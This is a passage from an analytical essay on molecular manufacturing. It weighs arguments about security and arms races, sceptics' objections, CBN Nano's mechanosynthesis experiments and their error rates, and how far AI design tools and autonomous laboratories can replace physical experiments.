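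In his view, states would gain security by using the new capacity to build defences quickly and on a scale that makes attack pointless. They would also need to show one another that these really were defences. Otherwise they would remain in the security dilemma, in which each side's protective weapons look threatening to the other and both keep building.

Drexler proposes checking through "structured transparency", which means revealing particular facts while keeping others secret. Inspectors might get access only at set times, or only with permission from several parties, while software removed sensitive details and blocked improper questions. An inspector could then learn whether a plant was making missiles without learning how it made anything else. AI could help both sides trust the equipment by writing its software together with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification.

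However, attackers can use the same capacity. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes this as a recurring problem in science, because deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. AI already presents this problem. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks.

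Drexler answers that another country's vast resources are not a threat unless it uses them against you. This is true, but a factory that makes interceptors could probably make missiles too. If it could switch within a day, an inspection that found only interceptors last month would give little assurance, and inspectors would have to watch the factory's orders continuously. Their job would be much easier if switching took months of visible retooling.

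He is most convincing about software. Proven code would leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, and defenders can copy a corrected program as easily as attackers can copy an attack. But a proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may itself be flawed, and old programs would stay in use for years. For physical weapons, he mostly asserts that defence could win. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* doesn't estimate how the cost of stopping an attack compares with the cost of launching one, though his case for lasting security depends on that comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide to his essays complained of "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically." The complaint is unfair to his argument about resources, which has explicit assumptions, but it is partly justified for his claims about physical defence.

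Drexler also expects uncertainty to encourage cooperation. Nobody can be confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows which algorithms will succeed, what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go. Betting a country's existence on dominance would therefore be reckless. Gubrud drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that doubt about a neighbour's plans was enough to start an arms race. Uncertainty makes both attacking and waiting riskier. A government that trusts its defences can wait more safely, so Drexler's argument also depends on whether defence can work.

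States that foresee all this have a reason to agree early, while each still thinks it could fall behind. Drexler doesn't expect them to agree soon. He wants analysts from rival countries to draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that leaders have them ready when events discredit their current policies. Official policy can stay competitive during these talks.

He even sees a use for military build-ups, as pressure on rivals to recognise their own interests. Here he relies on the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings, which describe the natural consequences of an act, and threats, which promise punishment. But a government watching an army grow across its border may not be able to tell whether it is being warned or threatened.

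### Umbrello and Baum's balance of benefits and harms

Umbrello and Baum asked a narrower question in 2018. If molecular manufacturing is possible, would it be good for society overall? They wanted to help people decide whether to fund research on it, and they wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The first six terms are the effects on general wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, AI and space travel, and X covers everything else. They put no numbers into the equation because they considered every term too complex to quantify. Instead, they give the direction of the effect in each sector and roughly how large it is.

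| Sector | Direction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| General wealth | Positive, probably modest | Cheap goods and medicine, but extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich, and a few owners might keep it |
| Environment | Positive and very large | Cleaner factories, cheap solar panels, removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military affairs | Tentatively positive | Easier nuclear disarmament, set against better weapons for terrorists and rogue states |
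| Other surveillance | Unclear | Detection of terrorists and dangerous research, set against oppression |
| AI | Negative, possibly large | Faster computers could leave people less time to make an AI safe |
| Space travel | Positive and large, but not urgent | Lighter, cheaper spacecraft and the use of materials from asteroids |
| Everything else | Unknown | Effects that nobody has identified; gray goo seemed too unlikely to matter |

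They expect much less from wealth than Drexler does. They cite a psychologist who attributes at most about 10 per cent of personal happiness to material conditions, and they wonder whether people would find less meaning in life if everything were plentiful. This is a problem for Drexler, whose argument depends on extra resources being worth less and less, so that people gain little from greed. If extra resources are worth very little, abundance is also a poor reason to keep the peace.

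The large environmental benefit comes mainly from addressing climate change. Building enough machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air would require an industry about the size of car manufacturing or somewhat smaller. Running them would be harder, because it would use about 1 per cent of the world's energy. Umbrello and Baum thought that cheap solar power from molecular manufacturing might effectively solve the problem. They expected some people to use the technology for strip mining or deforestation, but thought most would prefer the cleaner methods once those were cheap.

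Umbrello and Baum are more hopeful than Gubrud about military affairs. They point out that only about ten of some 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. The race between those two still endangered everyone else. They also argue that most states now want precise weapons with small yields, which are expensive. If molecular manufacturing made these cheap, governments might give up nuclear weapons, though Umbrello and Baum admit that armies would be more likely to use the replacements. Gubrud's and Altmann's work suggests instead that cheap, precise weapons would threaten nuclear arsenals and lead their owners to build more warheads.

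They thought the danger from terrorists and rogue states was also large and might cancel out the benefit of disarmament. They still judged the overall effect to be slightly positive, because few such groups want global destruction and better sensors could help catch those that do.

They thought the effect on AI would be harmful on balance. Faster computers could shorten the period in which an AI grows from below human ability to far above it, leaving people less time to train it to behave well. Better surveillance might help governments find careless developers, but it would create other problems.

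They then compared the largest effects. The benefits for environmental protection and nuclear disarmament seemed to roughly cancel out the harms from rogue violence and faster AI. They leaned towards a net benefit because climate change is well established, while the other risks are more speculative and depend more on politics and software than on manufacturing. But none of the effects is well quantified, they wrote, so "no definitive conclusion can be made", and the net effect would be negative if rogue violence or AI proved to be a relatively large risk.

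That caution is right, and the tie-breaker is weaker than it looks because a well-established risk is not necessarily a larger one. A small chance of human extinction could outweigh a near-certain but limited harm. The equation also adds up the sectors separately and, as Umbrello and Baum acknowledge, leaves out the connections between them, which matter a great deal if AI, automation and molecular manufacturing arrive together. If AI and ordinary robots come first, as in Drexler's ordering, they could make the solar panels and carbon-capture machines themselves, and ordinary mass production has already made solar panels far cheaper. Molecular manufacturing would then deserve much less credit for helping the climate, the benefit that tipped Umbrello and Baum's balance in its favour.

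## Sceptics, experiments and the feasibility of molecular manufacturing

Umbrello and Baum asked what molecular manufacturing would do if it worked. Chemists and physicists have argued for decades about whether it can work, mostly without experiments that could settle it. In 2025 and 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported experiments that bear directly on the dispute. If the results are correct, they answer two of the best-known objections fairly well but leave most of the others unanswered.

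### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, made the most famous case against assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. He pointed out that when two atoms bond in a chemical reaction, between five and 15 nearby atoms move at the same time, in a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction completely, a machine would have to hold all of them, and its fingers would not fit because they too would be made of atoms. Smalley called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, since an atom bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place. He thought both problems were fundamental.

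Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools, like enzymes, would not need to grip every atom in a reaction. Each would carry one small reactive group, and the solid it was building on would hold the neighbouring atoms in place.

The two men debated the point in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley argued that the comparison with enzymes counted against Drexler, because enzymes work in water and chemistry in water can't produce steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would work by positioning molecules, without water. Smalley then wrote that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love.

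Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes build proteins without them. But ribosomes carry out one family of reactions, in water, with parts that evolution has refined for billions of years. Smalley could still ask whether simple pushing would work for hard materials in a vacuum. The closest evidence at the time came from Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan, who in 2003 used force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, which was still far from building anything.

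### Heat, water and surfaces

The British physicist Richard Jones, whose book *Soft Machines* appeared in 2004, raised objections that have nothing to do with fingers. One is that very small objects at room temperature never keep still. If a tool's support behaves like a spring of stiffness k, heat makes the tool wander from its intended position by a typical distance

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a σ of about 0.02 nanometres. That is small compared with the bond between two carbon atoms, which is about 0.15 nanometres long. If the stiffness is only 0.1 newtons per metre, σ rises to 0.2 nanometres and the tool will often meet the wrong atom. This is the main reason Drexler wanted to build with stiff, diamond-like materials.

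Water adds to the difficulty because its molecules constantly batter a nanoscale object and its drag stops the object almost as soon as the push stops. Surfaces that come close together also tend to stick. Living cells make use of these effects, since random jostling and surface forces help proteins fold and find their partners. Jones concluded that engineers should imitate cells, and that gears and bearings were probably the wrong machinery for this scale.

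Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) had avoided the water by putting stiff machines in a sealed vacuum, but Jones listed problems that would remain. The surface atoms of a tiny diamond gear might rearrange themselves, so that the gear lost its shape. Friction across the vast internal surfaces of a nanofactory might generate too much heat. Raw materials would also have to enter from outside without bringing in stray molecules that could ruin a reactive tool. Jones doubted that the engineering would work, but he did not argue that any law of physics forbids such machines. Doubts about engineering are harder to prove or disprove on paper.

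The US National Research Council reached a similar position in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the American nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that people could calculate how molecular manufacturing might perform, but did not think anyone could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of real systems. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models. This position fell between the endorsement that supporters wanted and the dismissal that Smalley might have written. It seems right in hindsight, because theory could not settle the remaining questions.

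### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was one of the few sceptics who tried the experiment. In a 2004 exchange with Chris Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing, he asked practical questions that the theorists had mostly ignored, such as how one molecular tool would find another to prepare it for use. Moriarty knew how long it took to get a good microscope tip, and he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

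The theorists had found a version of the sticky-finger problem in their own calculations. David Mann, Freitas, Merkle and a colleague had simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but pulling the tool away could tear the pair off again. A tool containing germanium failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, and only an experiment can show which result is right.

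Moriarty nevertheless approved of the effort and joined it. His group began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poorly resolved images. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move a damaged tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon mostly needs only heating to about 1,200 °C. The group switched to silicon and managed to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth by force alone, which showed mechanical control of bonds but did not add any atoms to the surface.

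Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators hoped to have large numbers of tools working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. A computational physicist reviewing this history in 2023 judged research on building diamond this way to be fairly dead, and guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current pace, if they were ever built. Moriarty said the same year that nobody had used a scanning probe to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

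Those judgements were fair on the public evidence, but some of the work had moved into a private company. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Damian Allis, a scientist at the company, joined it in 2008, when it was called Nanofactory Corporation. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle coauthored its three main papers, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the research.

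### The upside-down microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. The result depends on the last few atoms of the tip, and researchers often don't know how those atoms are arranged. This is a problem for imaging and a much bigger one for chemistry, where the tip is one of the two reacting objects.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got around this by swapping the roles of probe and surface. They gave the moving probe a flat end, on which they build, and scattered tall molecules over the surface below it. Each upright molecule acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. To make a probe, the team etched a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heated it to 1,200 °C for five minutes,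 which left a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at the top. They had also tried shaping probes inside the microscope, but a good one took from a few hours to a month to make, as Moriarty would have expected.

The molecule has a rigid cage for a body and three flexible legs that attach to the silicon. Its head is a pair of carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the pair to protect it, and a germanium atom joins it to the cage. Chemists make these molecules in bulk by ordinary methods, so the researchers know the structure of the tool before they start. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but those give a faint image or none, and the researchers can pick another.

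The December 2025 experiment removed single hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated probe. After removing the iodine cap, the team set the voltage to zero, so no current flowed, and moved the bare carbon end towards one hydrogen atom. Carbon binds hydrogen more strongly than silicon does, but at a distance an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents the transfer. At 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, heat does almost nothing to help the hydrogen cross it. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks until the hydrogen moves over, so pushing the two together determines when and where the reaction happens.

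The chemistry was very reliable from the start, with 27 of 28 attempts removing one hydrogen atom. The aim was still fairly poor, as seven of those 27 removed the wrong atom. In the one failure, the tool apparently broke between approaches, and the next push stripped a large patch of the surface.

### Placing carbon and removing silicon

The next step was to add material. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they placed pairs of carbon atoms in a preprint dated May 2026:

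1. They image a small area of hydrogen-coated silicon and choose a place to build.
2. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
3. Away from that place, they raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off a molecule.
4. They line up the uncapped molecule with the middle of the reactive pair, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
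5. They push the probe and molecule together, pull them apart and take a new image. If nothing has changed, they try again 0.05 nanometres deeper.
6. When the image changes, they move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

According to the team's simulations, the end of the carbon pair bonds to one silicon atom during the push. During the pull, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the free end of the pair folds over and bonds to the second silicon atom. Voltage prepares the site and the tool, but mechanical motion alone makes the bond.

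The researchers then repeated the procedure to arrange nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also pushed a second pair onto a pair already in place, which produced a chain of four carbon atoms. With four successive placements, they made two such chains side by side.

In the June companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used silicon without the hydrogen coating. On this surface, the same molecule left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To remove silicon deliberately, the team made a new tool by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more firmly. The new tool removed silicon every time.

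| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one chosen hydrogen atom | 4 K | 20 of 28 | 71% | 53–85% |
| Place a carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
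| Remove a silicon atom | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Remove a silicon atom | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

These results are a good answer to the sticky-finger objection. The tool has to release its carbon pair, and it usually does, even though the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds are almost equal. Replacing germanium with carbon produced a tool that keeps the pair instead. Blue and colleagues credit this to the change of a single atom, although they had also shortened the molecule's legs. In either case, chemists can adjust how strongly a tool holds its carbon pair.

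Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was right that the atoms around a reaction matter, but preparing the surface removed the need for the extra fingers he thought would be required to control them. The experiment used one tool and a simple up-and-down motion, with nothing holding the surrounding atoms. With two reactive silicon atoms in a field of hydrogen, the carbon pair had practically one place to go and went there 93 per cent of the time. On bare silicon it had many places to go, and the researchers could plan only about five operations in a row before they lost control of the pattern.

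The drop to 84 per cent in the last carbon step may have been due to crowding. By then the new carbon had a finished chain next to it, and the researchers suspect that in some failures it bonded to that chain. In a dense solid, a new atom would have reactive neighbours nearly everywhere. If crowding makes errors more common, Smalley's objection could become relevant again as structures grow.

### How far to trust the results

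All of this evidence comes from one company with a strong interest in the outcome. Future Timeline (2026) noted that the May paper had yet to undergo peer review, and *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Posch, 2026) still treated it as pre-publication work in July. It is less clear whether the December paper has been peer reviewed. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), an abstract for a June conference, calls the work "recently published", which may mean only that the preprint was out.

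No other laboratory appears to have repeated any of the experiments. Blue and colleagues declare that they have filed patents and that every author works or has worked for the company. They keep the underlying data private as intellectual property, although academics may request it. They acknowledge using Microsoft Copilot to simulate peer reviewers' comments, which does not replace replication by an independent group.

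There are still good reasons to take the results seriously. The researchers report their failures, including ones they can't explain. They check each product with a second molecule, and the images mostly match their simulations. Ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, changed the molecules in the same way as the voltage did, so the iodine cap probably does come off as they say. But microscope images don't identify atoms directly. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution. They also say that another method produces the same carbon pairs on silicon, but that comparison comes from the company's own unpublished work. The evidence that the researchers repeatedly placed something at a chosen site seems strong, while the evidence for the product's exact structure seems somewhat weaker.

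### What a 93 per cent success rate allows

A success rate of 93 per cent is high for a first demonstration, but manufacturing needs a far higher one because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the product, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 0.07% | practically none |
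| 99% | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | practically none |
| 99.99993% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 50% |

The reported success rates fit what the company has built so far. Multiplying the four carbon rates gives a 70 per cent chance of completing the two side-by-side chains without a mistake. At 93 per cent a step, nine placements in a row succeed about half the time, so the X was achievable. That rate would have been too low for a pattern ten times as large.

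An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate near 7 in 10 million. A million carbon pairs would make a solid cube less than 30 nanometres wide, far too small to see. The perfect record for removing silicon doesn't show that such accuracy is within reach, because a run of 163 successes is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only 13 per cent of the time. Showing an error rate of 7 in 10 million directly would take more than four million consecutive successes. The "100 per cent" also refers only to whether the tool took a silicon atom. Sometimes a second atom came loose and stayed on the surface as debris.

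This arithmetic assumes that mistakes can't be repaired, and error correction would change the result a great deal. If a system finds and repairs a share c of its errors, its error rate falls from e to e(1 − c). Starting from 7 per cent, it would have to repair 99,999 of every 100,000 errors to reach 7 in 10 million. Living cells achieve something comparable when they copy DNA. The copying enzyme by itself makes roughly one mistake in 100,000 letters, and later checks reduce this to about one in a billion.

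If the tool simply does nothing when it fails, the operator can try again, and a 7 per cent failure rate adds only about 8 per cent more attempts. Failures that leave the wrong atoms in the wrong place are more serious. Of the 24 failures among the 351 carbon attempts, nine removed a hydrogen atom from the surface and 11 gave one-off results that the researchers could not explain, which makes it hard to design a repair for them.

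Blue and colleagues showed what they call "a preliminary form of error correction" by using another molecule to pick up a stray silicon atom. A carbon factory would also need a tool that removes misplaced carbon, but the published success counts cover only hydrogen and silicon.

Another approach is to build small blocks, test them and throw away the bad ones. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, it would take an average of about two attempts to make a good ten-step block, but about 1,400 to make a good hundred-step block. Blocks would therefore have to stay very small until accuracy improved, and joining them would need a separate reliable operation. Designers could also make products that tolerate faults, as makers of memory chips do by including spare cells. Fault tolerance would suit a computer or a strong fibre better than a tiny gear, where one misplaced atom might jam the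 teeth.

### One probe and a great many atoms

None of the three papers reports how long an operation takes. It can't be very quick, because the researchers take an image after every push and then move to a fresh molecule. If they could place one carbon pair a minute without stopping, Drexler's cube of 10⁸ atoms, 0.1 micrometres on a side, would take 95 years. Software might do the aiming faster, but there would still be only one probe. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules.

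Smalley had made this point in 2001. A single machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make 12 grams of carbon. Drexler always answered that enormous numbers of machines would work in parallel. If each manipulator performed a million operations a second, the rate he calculated, and placed two atoms each time, making a kilogram of carbon in an hour would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ manipulators.

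The CBN experiments offer little help with this. The surface holds many molecules, but the researchers use them one at a time, and each can deliver only one carbon pair. A factory would have to recharge its tools and keep supplying them with feedstock. Engineers might build arrays of probes, but each would need to be aligned separately to within a fraction of an atom's width, and fluctuations that a patient operator can correct on one probe would affect all of them at once.

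Jones's objections about heat are also mostly unanswered. Carbon placement has worked only at 4 K, in an ultra-high vacuum. By the formula for thermal motion, a tool moves about 8.7 times as far at room temperature as at 4 K. Removing silicon at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is encouraging because σ is already half its room-temperature value. But removing an atom from a solid requires less precision than placing one exactly.

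Researchers have partly answered Moriarty's complaint about three-dimensional structures. Cowie and colleagues formed new bonds between carbon atoms on top of earlier work, which goes beyond sliding molecules across a flat surface. Still, the largest chain contains four carbon atoms, and the 18-atom X is a single layer of separate pairs. Blue and colleagues removed about ten silicon atoms to make an L-shaped pit. Nobody has yet built a solid block this way, even one a few atoms high.

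Unlike a block, a working machine would need parts that move against each other without fusing, something to drive them and a way to release finished products from the surface. The company has reported none of these.

Self-copying is even further away. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle calculated that nine kinds of molecular tool could build diamond, and more of the same tools, through 65 sequences of reactions. The new experiments have shown roughly two of the basic operations, removing hydrogen and placing carbon pairs, and on silicon instead of diamond. Chemists make the tools in flasks, the probes are made by etching and heating in furnaces, and the microscope that positions everything is a large machine full of wires, metal and liquid helium. The system can't make any of its own parts, so its closure is zero. An arms race with a doubling time of 15 minutes depends on self-copying, and the sceptics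 have had to concede very little about it.

### The route through proteins and DNA

Drexler's original plan started with proteins. Bacteria can make trillions of copies of a designed protein overnight, and proteins work in warm water, where Jones said nanotechnology should begin. Researchers also build with DNA. In a method called DNA origami, they mix a long strand with a couple of hundred short ones that bind to chosen parts of it and pull it into shape. A single test tube can produce billions of nearly identical objects, and teams have used the method to make boxes, hinges, rotating arms and motors.

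Recent designs have become more machine-like. In 2025 Anna Lauko, Sam Pellock and colleagues, working with David Baker at the University of Washington, reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that break a type of chemical bond in several steps. Such an enzyme has to hold its target correctly at each step, which makes it much harder to design than a protein that keeps one shape. The same year, Amy Guo, Tanja Kortemme and colleagues in California designed proteins that switch between two shapes, as a moving part must. A group at the University of Stuttgart built DNA rafts that change shape on command, deform an artificial cell and help to open channels in its membrane.

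Each of these would have looked remarkable when Smalley and Drexler were arguing, but they are still components, far from the machines Drexler imagined. Chemists have also made a small molecular arm that picks up a cargo in one place and releases it in another. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive the arm, so every arm in the flask makes the same move at the same time. This makes it easy to run many arms at once, but it provides no way to control one arm separately.

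The larger problem is that proteins and DNA bend easily, so a tool mounted on them moves too much to target one atom rather than its neighbour. Enzymes avoid this by wrapping around their target and holding it closely. That works for a molecule that fits the enzyme's pocket but is much harder on the flat face of a growing crystal. Cells make hard materials such as shell and bone, but their proteins mainly guide where crystals grow and don't place each atom.

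Drexler's second generation was supposed to bridge this gap, but nobody has demonstrated the first step towards it, a designed protein that repeatedly adds a chosen fragment to a chosen site on a solid. Even a modest success might matter more than raising CBN's 93 per cent to 99, because trillions of proteins could work at once, at room temperature and without a microscope.

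## How far machine intelligence can replace laboratory work

How long it takes to find a protein that can build something solid depends on how much of the search can be done on a computer. Yudkowsky's week-long route to molecular manufacturing assumes that nearly all of it can. On this view, a superhuman designer would know the relevant physics, learn far more from existing data than people do, and get a working machine after very few trials. Many people who simulate or build molecules professionally disagree. They think physical tests limit how fast the work can go, however intelligent the designer, because a design depends on details that nobody has measured or can calculate well enough.

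In one exchange, the two sides discussed whether 10,000 of the best scientists could design working nanotechnology if they had a billion years to think, a fixed supply of computing power and almost no new experiments. One participant guessed that the chance was 40 per cent. Another, who ran a molecular nanotechnology company, put it at zero. These estimates can't be tested directly, but researchers have measured how well programs predict molecules and how much AI can do in a laboratory.

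### What a computer can calculate

Physicists have known since the 1920s which equation governs the electrons in a molecule, so in principle chemistry is a matter of calculation. The trouble is that every electron affects every other. Describing N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes

K^(3N) numbers

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing those electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers even on a coarse grid of ten points along each axis, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Greater intelligence doesn't reduce that number, though quantum computers may eventually avoid the problem for some molecules.

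Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons rather than following each one. Its computing time usually grows with the cube of the number of electrons. For the standard form of coupled cluster, a more accurate method, computing time grows with the seventh power. The table is based on one minute for 100 electrons with each method, which understates the time for coupled cluster.

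| Electrons | Density functional theory | Coupled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 190 million years |

These limits can be loosened. Newer versions of both methods save time by ignoring weak interactions between distant electrons, and a superhuman AI might find better shortcuts. But each shortcut gives up some accuracy, and often only an experiment can show whether the lost accuracy mattered.

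Small errors in calculated energies can matter a great deal in mechanosynthesis. Suppose a tool can either leave its carbon on the workpiece or pull it away, and a calculation favours leaving it by 0.2 electronvolts. If heat decides the outcome, the odds are about e^(ΔE/k_BT), where ΔE is the energy difference. At room temperature, 0.2 electronvolts gives odds of roughly 2,400 to 1. Common versions of density functional theory can misjudge reaction energies by about that much, so the true odds might be even, or nearly six million to one. The contradictory simulations of the germanium tool show how much the result can depend on the method.

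A designer can partly avoid this by choosing reactions with a wide margin. An error of 0.2 electronvolts matters little when a reaction is favored by one electronvolt. CBN's removal of hydrogen rarely failed, probably because it had a margin like this. But a tool that places carbon must also release it, so its margin will often be small.

Gears, bearings and struts are much easier to model because their bonds aren't supposed to change. A program can treat each bond as a spring, which takes far less computing, and the designer can allow for errors by making a part thicker or running it more slowly. MSEP.one, an open-source design program that Drexler helped to launch, began with stiff, diamond-like parts of this kind. He hopes users will build a library of components until chemists can argue about a particular factory design instead of the general idea. Such a library could provide good evidence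 that a gear would turn once it existed, but making the gear would take a long series of reactions, which programs model worst.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that atomic-scale uncertainty can grow through chaotic motion until it affects large objects, making some events unpredictable at any level of intelligence. This is true, but the uncertainty matters less to engineers than to forecasters, because engineers can choose designs that work despite it. Enzymes, for example, work in water even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule through it.

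### Programs that learn from measurements

A program can predict a protein's structure without solving the equations that govern how it folds. A protein may take a thousandth of a second to fold, and a detailed simulation advances by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so following the whole process takes around a trillion steps. AlphaFold 2 avoided this simulation and has saved an enormous amount of laboratory work, but it had to learn from protein structures that laboratories had spent several decades measuring.

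Protein design has improved as well. Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues reported in 2025 that their program BindCraft could design proteins that stick to a chosen target. On average, about 46 per cent of the designs they tested worked, with rates from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target. Chai Discovery claimed a 16 per cent success rate that year for antibodies, which are harder to design. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that worked for half of the targets. Researchers had previously screened thousands of designs to find one that worked. These results are the best evidence that better design can replace trials, although the antibody figures come from a company selling the technology.

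Binding to a target is a modest task compared with working as part of a machine. A device might have ten new parts, each with a 46 per cent chance of working. If a designer orders the whole device at once, all ten parts will work in about one attempt in 2,400. If the designer tests each part separately and replaces the failures, it takes about 22 tests on average to get ten good parts. Testing the parts separately still requires a laboratory and at least a few rounds of waiting, and it doesn't show whether the parts work together.

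Programs can also learn to predict the forces between atoms. In 2025 Meta and its research partners released more than 100 million density functional calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms, so that others could train models on them. Such models can approximate the results of the original method about 10,000 times faster. That removes much of the computation shown in the table, but the models inherit the errors of their training calculations. They may also be badly wrong about unfamiliar arrangements, and a strained molecule pressed against a crystal is fairly unfamiliar. Correcting the models would take measurements, and the few hundred carbon placements that Cowie and colleagues attempted are a very small set compared with AlphaFold's training data.

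### Laboratories that run themselves

Measurements get cheaper if machines can do the experiments. In an automated laboratory, a program designs an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the program uses that result to choose the next experiment. Researchers call this a closed loop when no person has to intervene between rounds.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe one of the largest examples in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks and asked the model to lower the cost of making a protein using cell extract instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the recipes, software checked that the equipment could handle them, and robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 recipes. The best one cost $422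 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the $698 that another group had reported.

People still prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, results from some identical mixtures varied by more than 40 per cent, so staff changed the stock solutions until the typical variation fell to 17 per cent. They later bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed, changed the DNA and improved the cell extract. Before the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the other group's paper. Results improved sharply in that round, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* fairly called the limitations significant.

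One result suggests that laboratory work will be hard to skip. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29, about a tenth as much, in the plates that the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there.

The experiment also shows the value of running tests in parallel. Each reaction needed about 20 hours, so testing the recipes one at a time would have taken 67 years. Six rounds, with all the reactions in each round run at once, would take only five days of reaction time. Most of the six months was therefore spent on something other than waiting for reactions, and better robots and planning could presumably shorten that time.

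Smaller experiments need less human help. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes to match a target pattern of light absorption. It completed six campaigns of 48 rounds each without human intervention, at roughly five minutes a round. A language model reached the target in fewer rounds than a standard statistical method. This is encouraging, but six campaigns are a small sample, and mixing dyes is an easy problem in which success can be measured exactly.

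In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) had an AI agent compare oxidants, chemicals that take electrons from others. The agent chose measurements, interpreted them and flagged failed reactions. Its ranking matched the one from a conventional script, and organic chemists confirmed its interpretation of the data. People had set the limits of the experiments beforehand, and any action that changed the state of the equipment needed authorisation.

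Finding out why an experiment failed is harder to automate. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) reports three case studies. In the first, an agent noticed that a result was wrong and offered an explanation, but a human operator found the cause. In the second, the agent found the causes and the operator decided which problems were worth fixing. In the third, the agent worked alone on a set task with fixed resources. These cases suggest that humans are doing less of the well-defined work, though three cases are too few to establish a trend.

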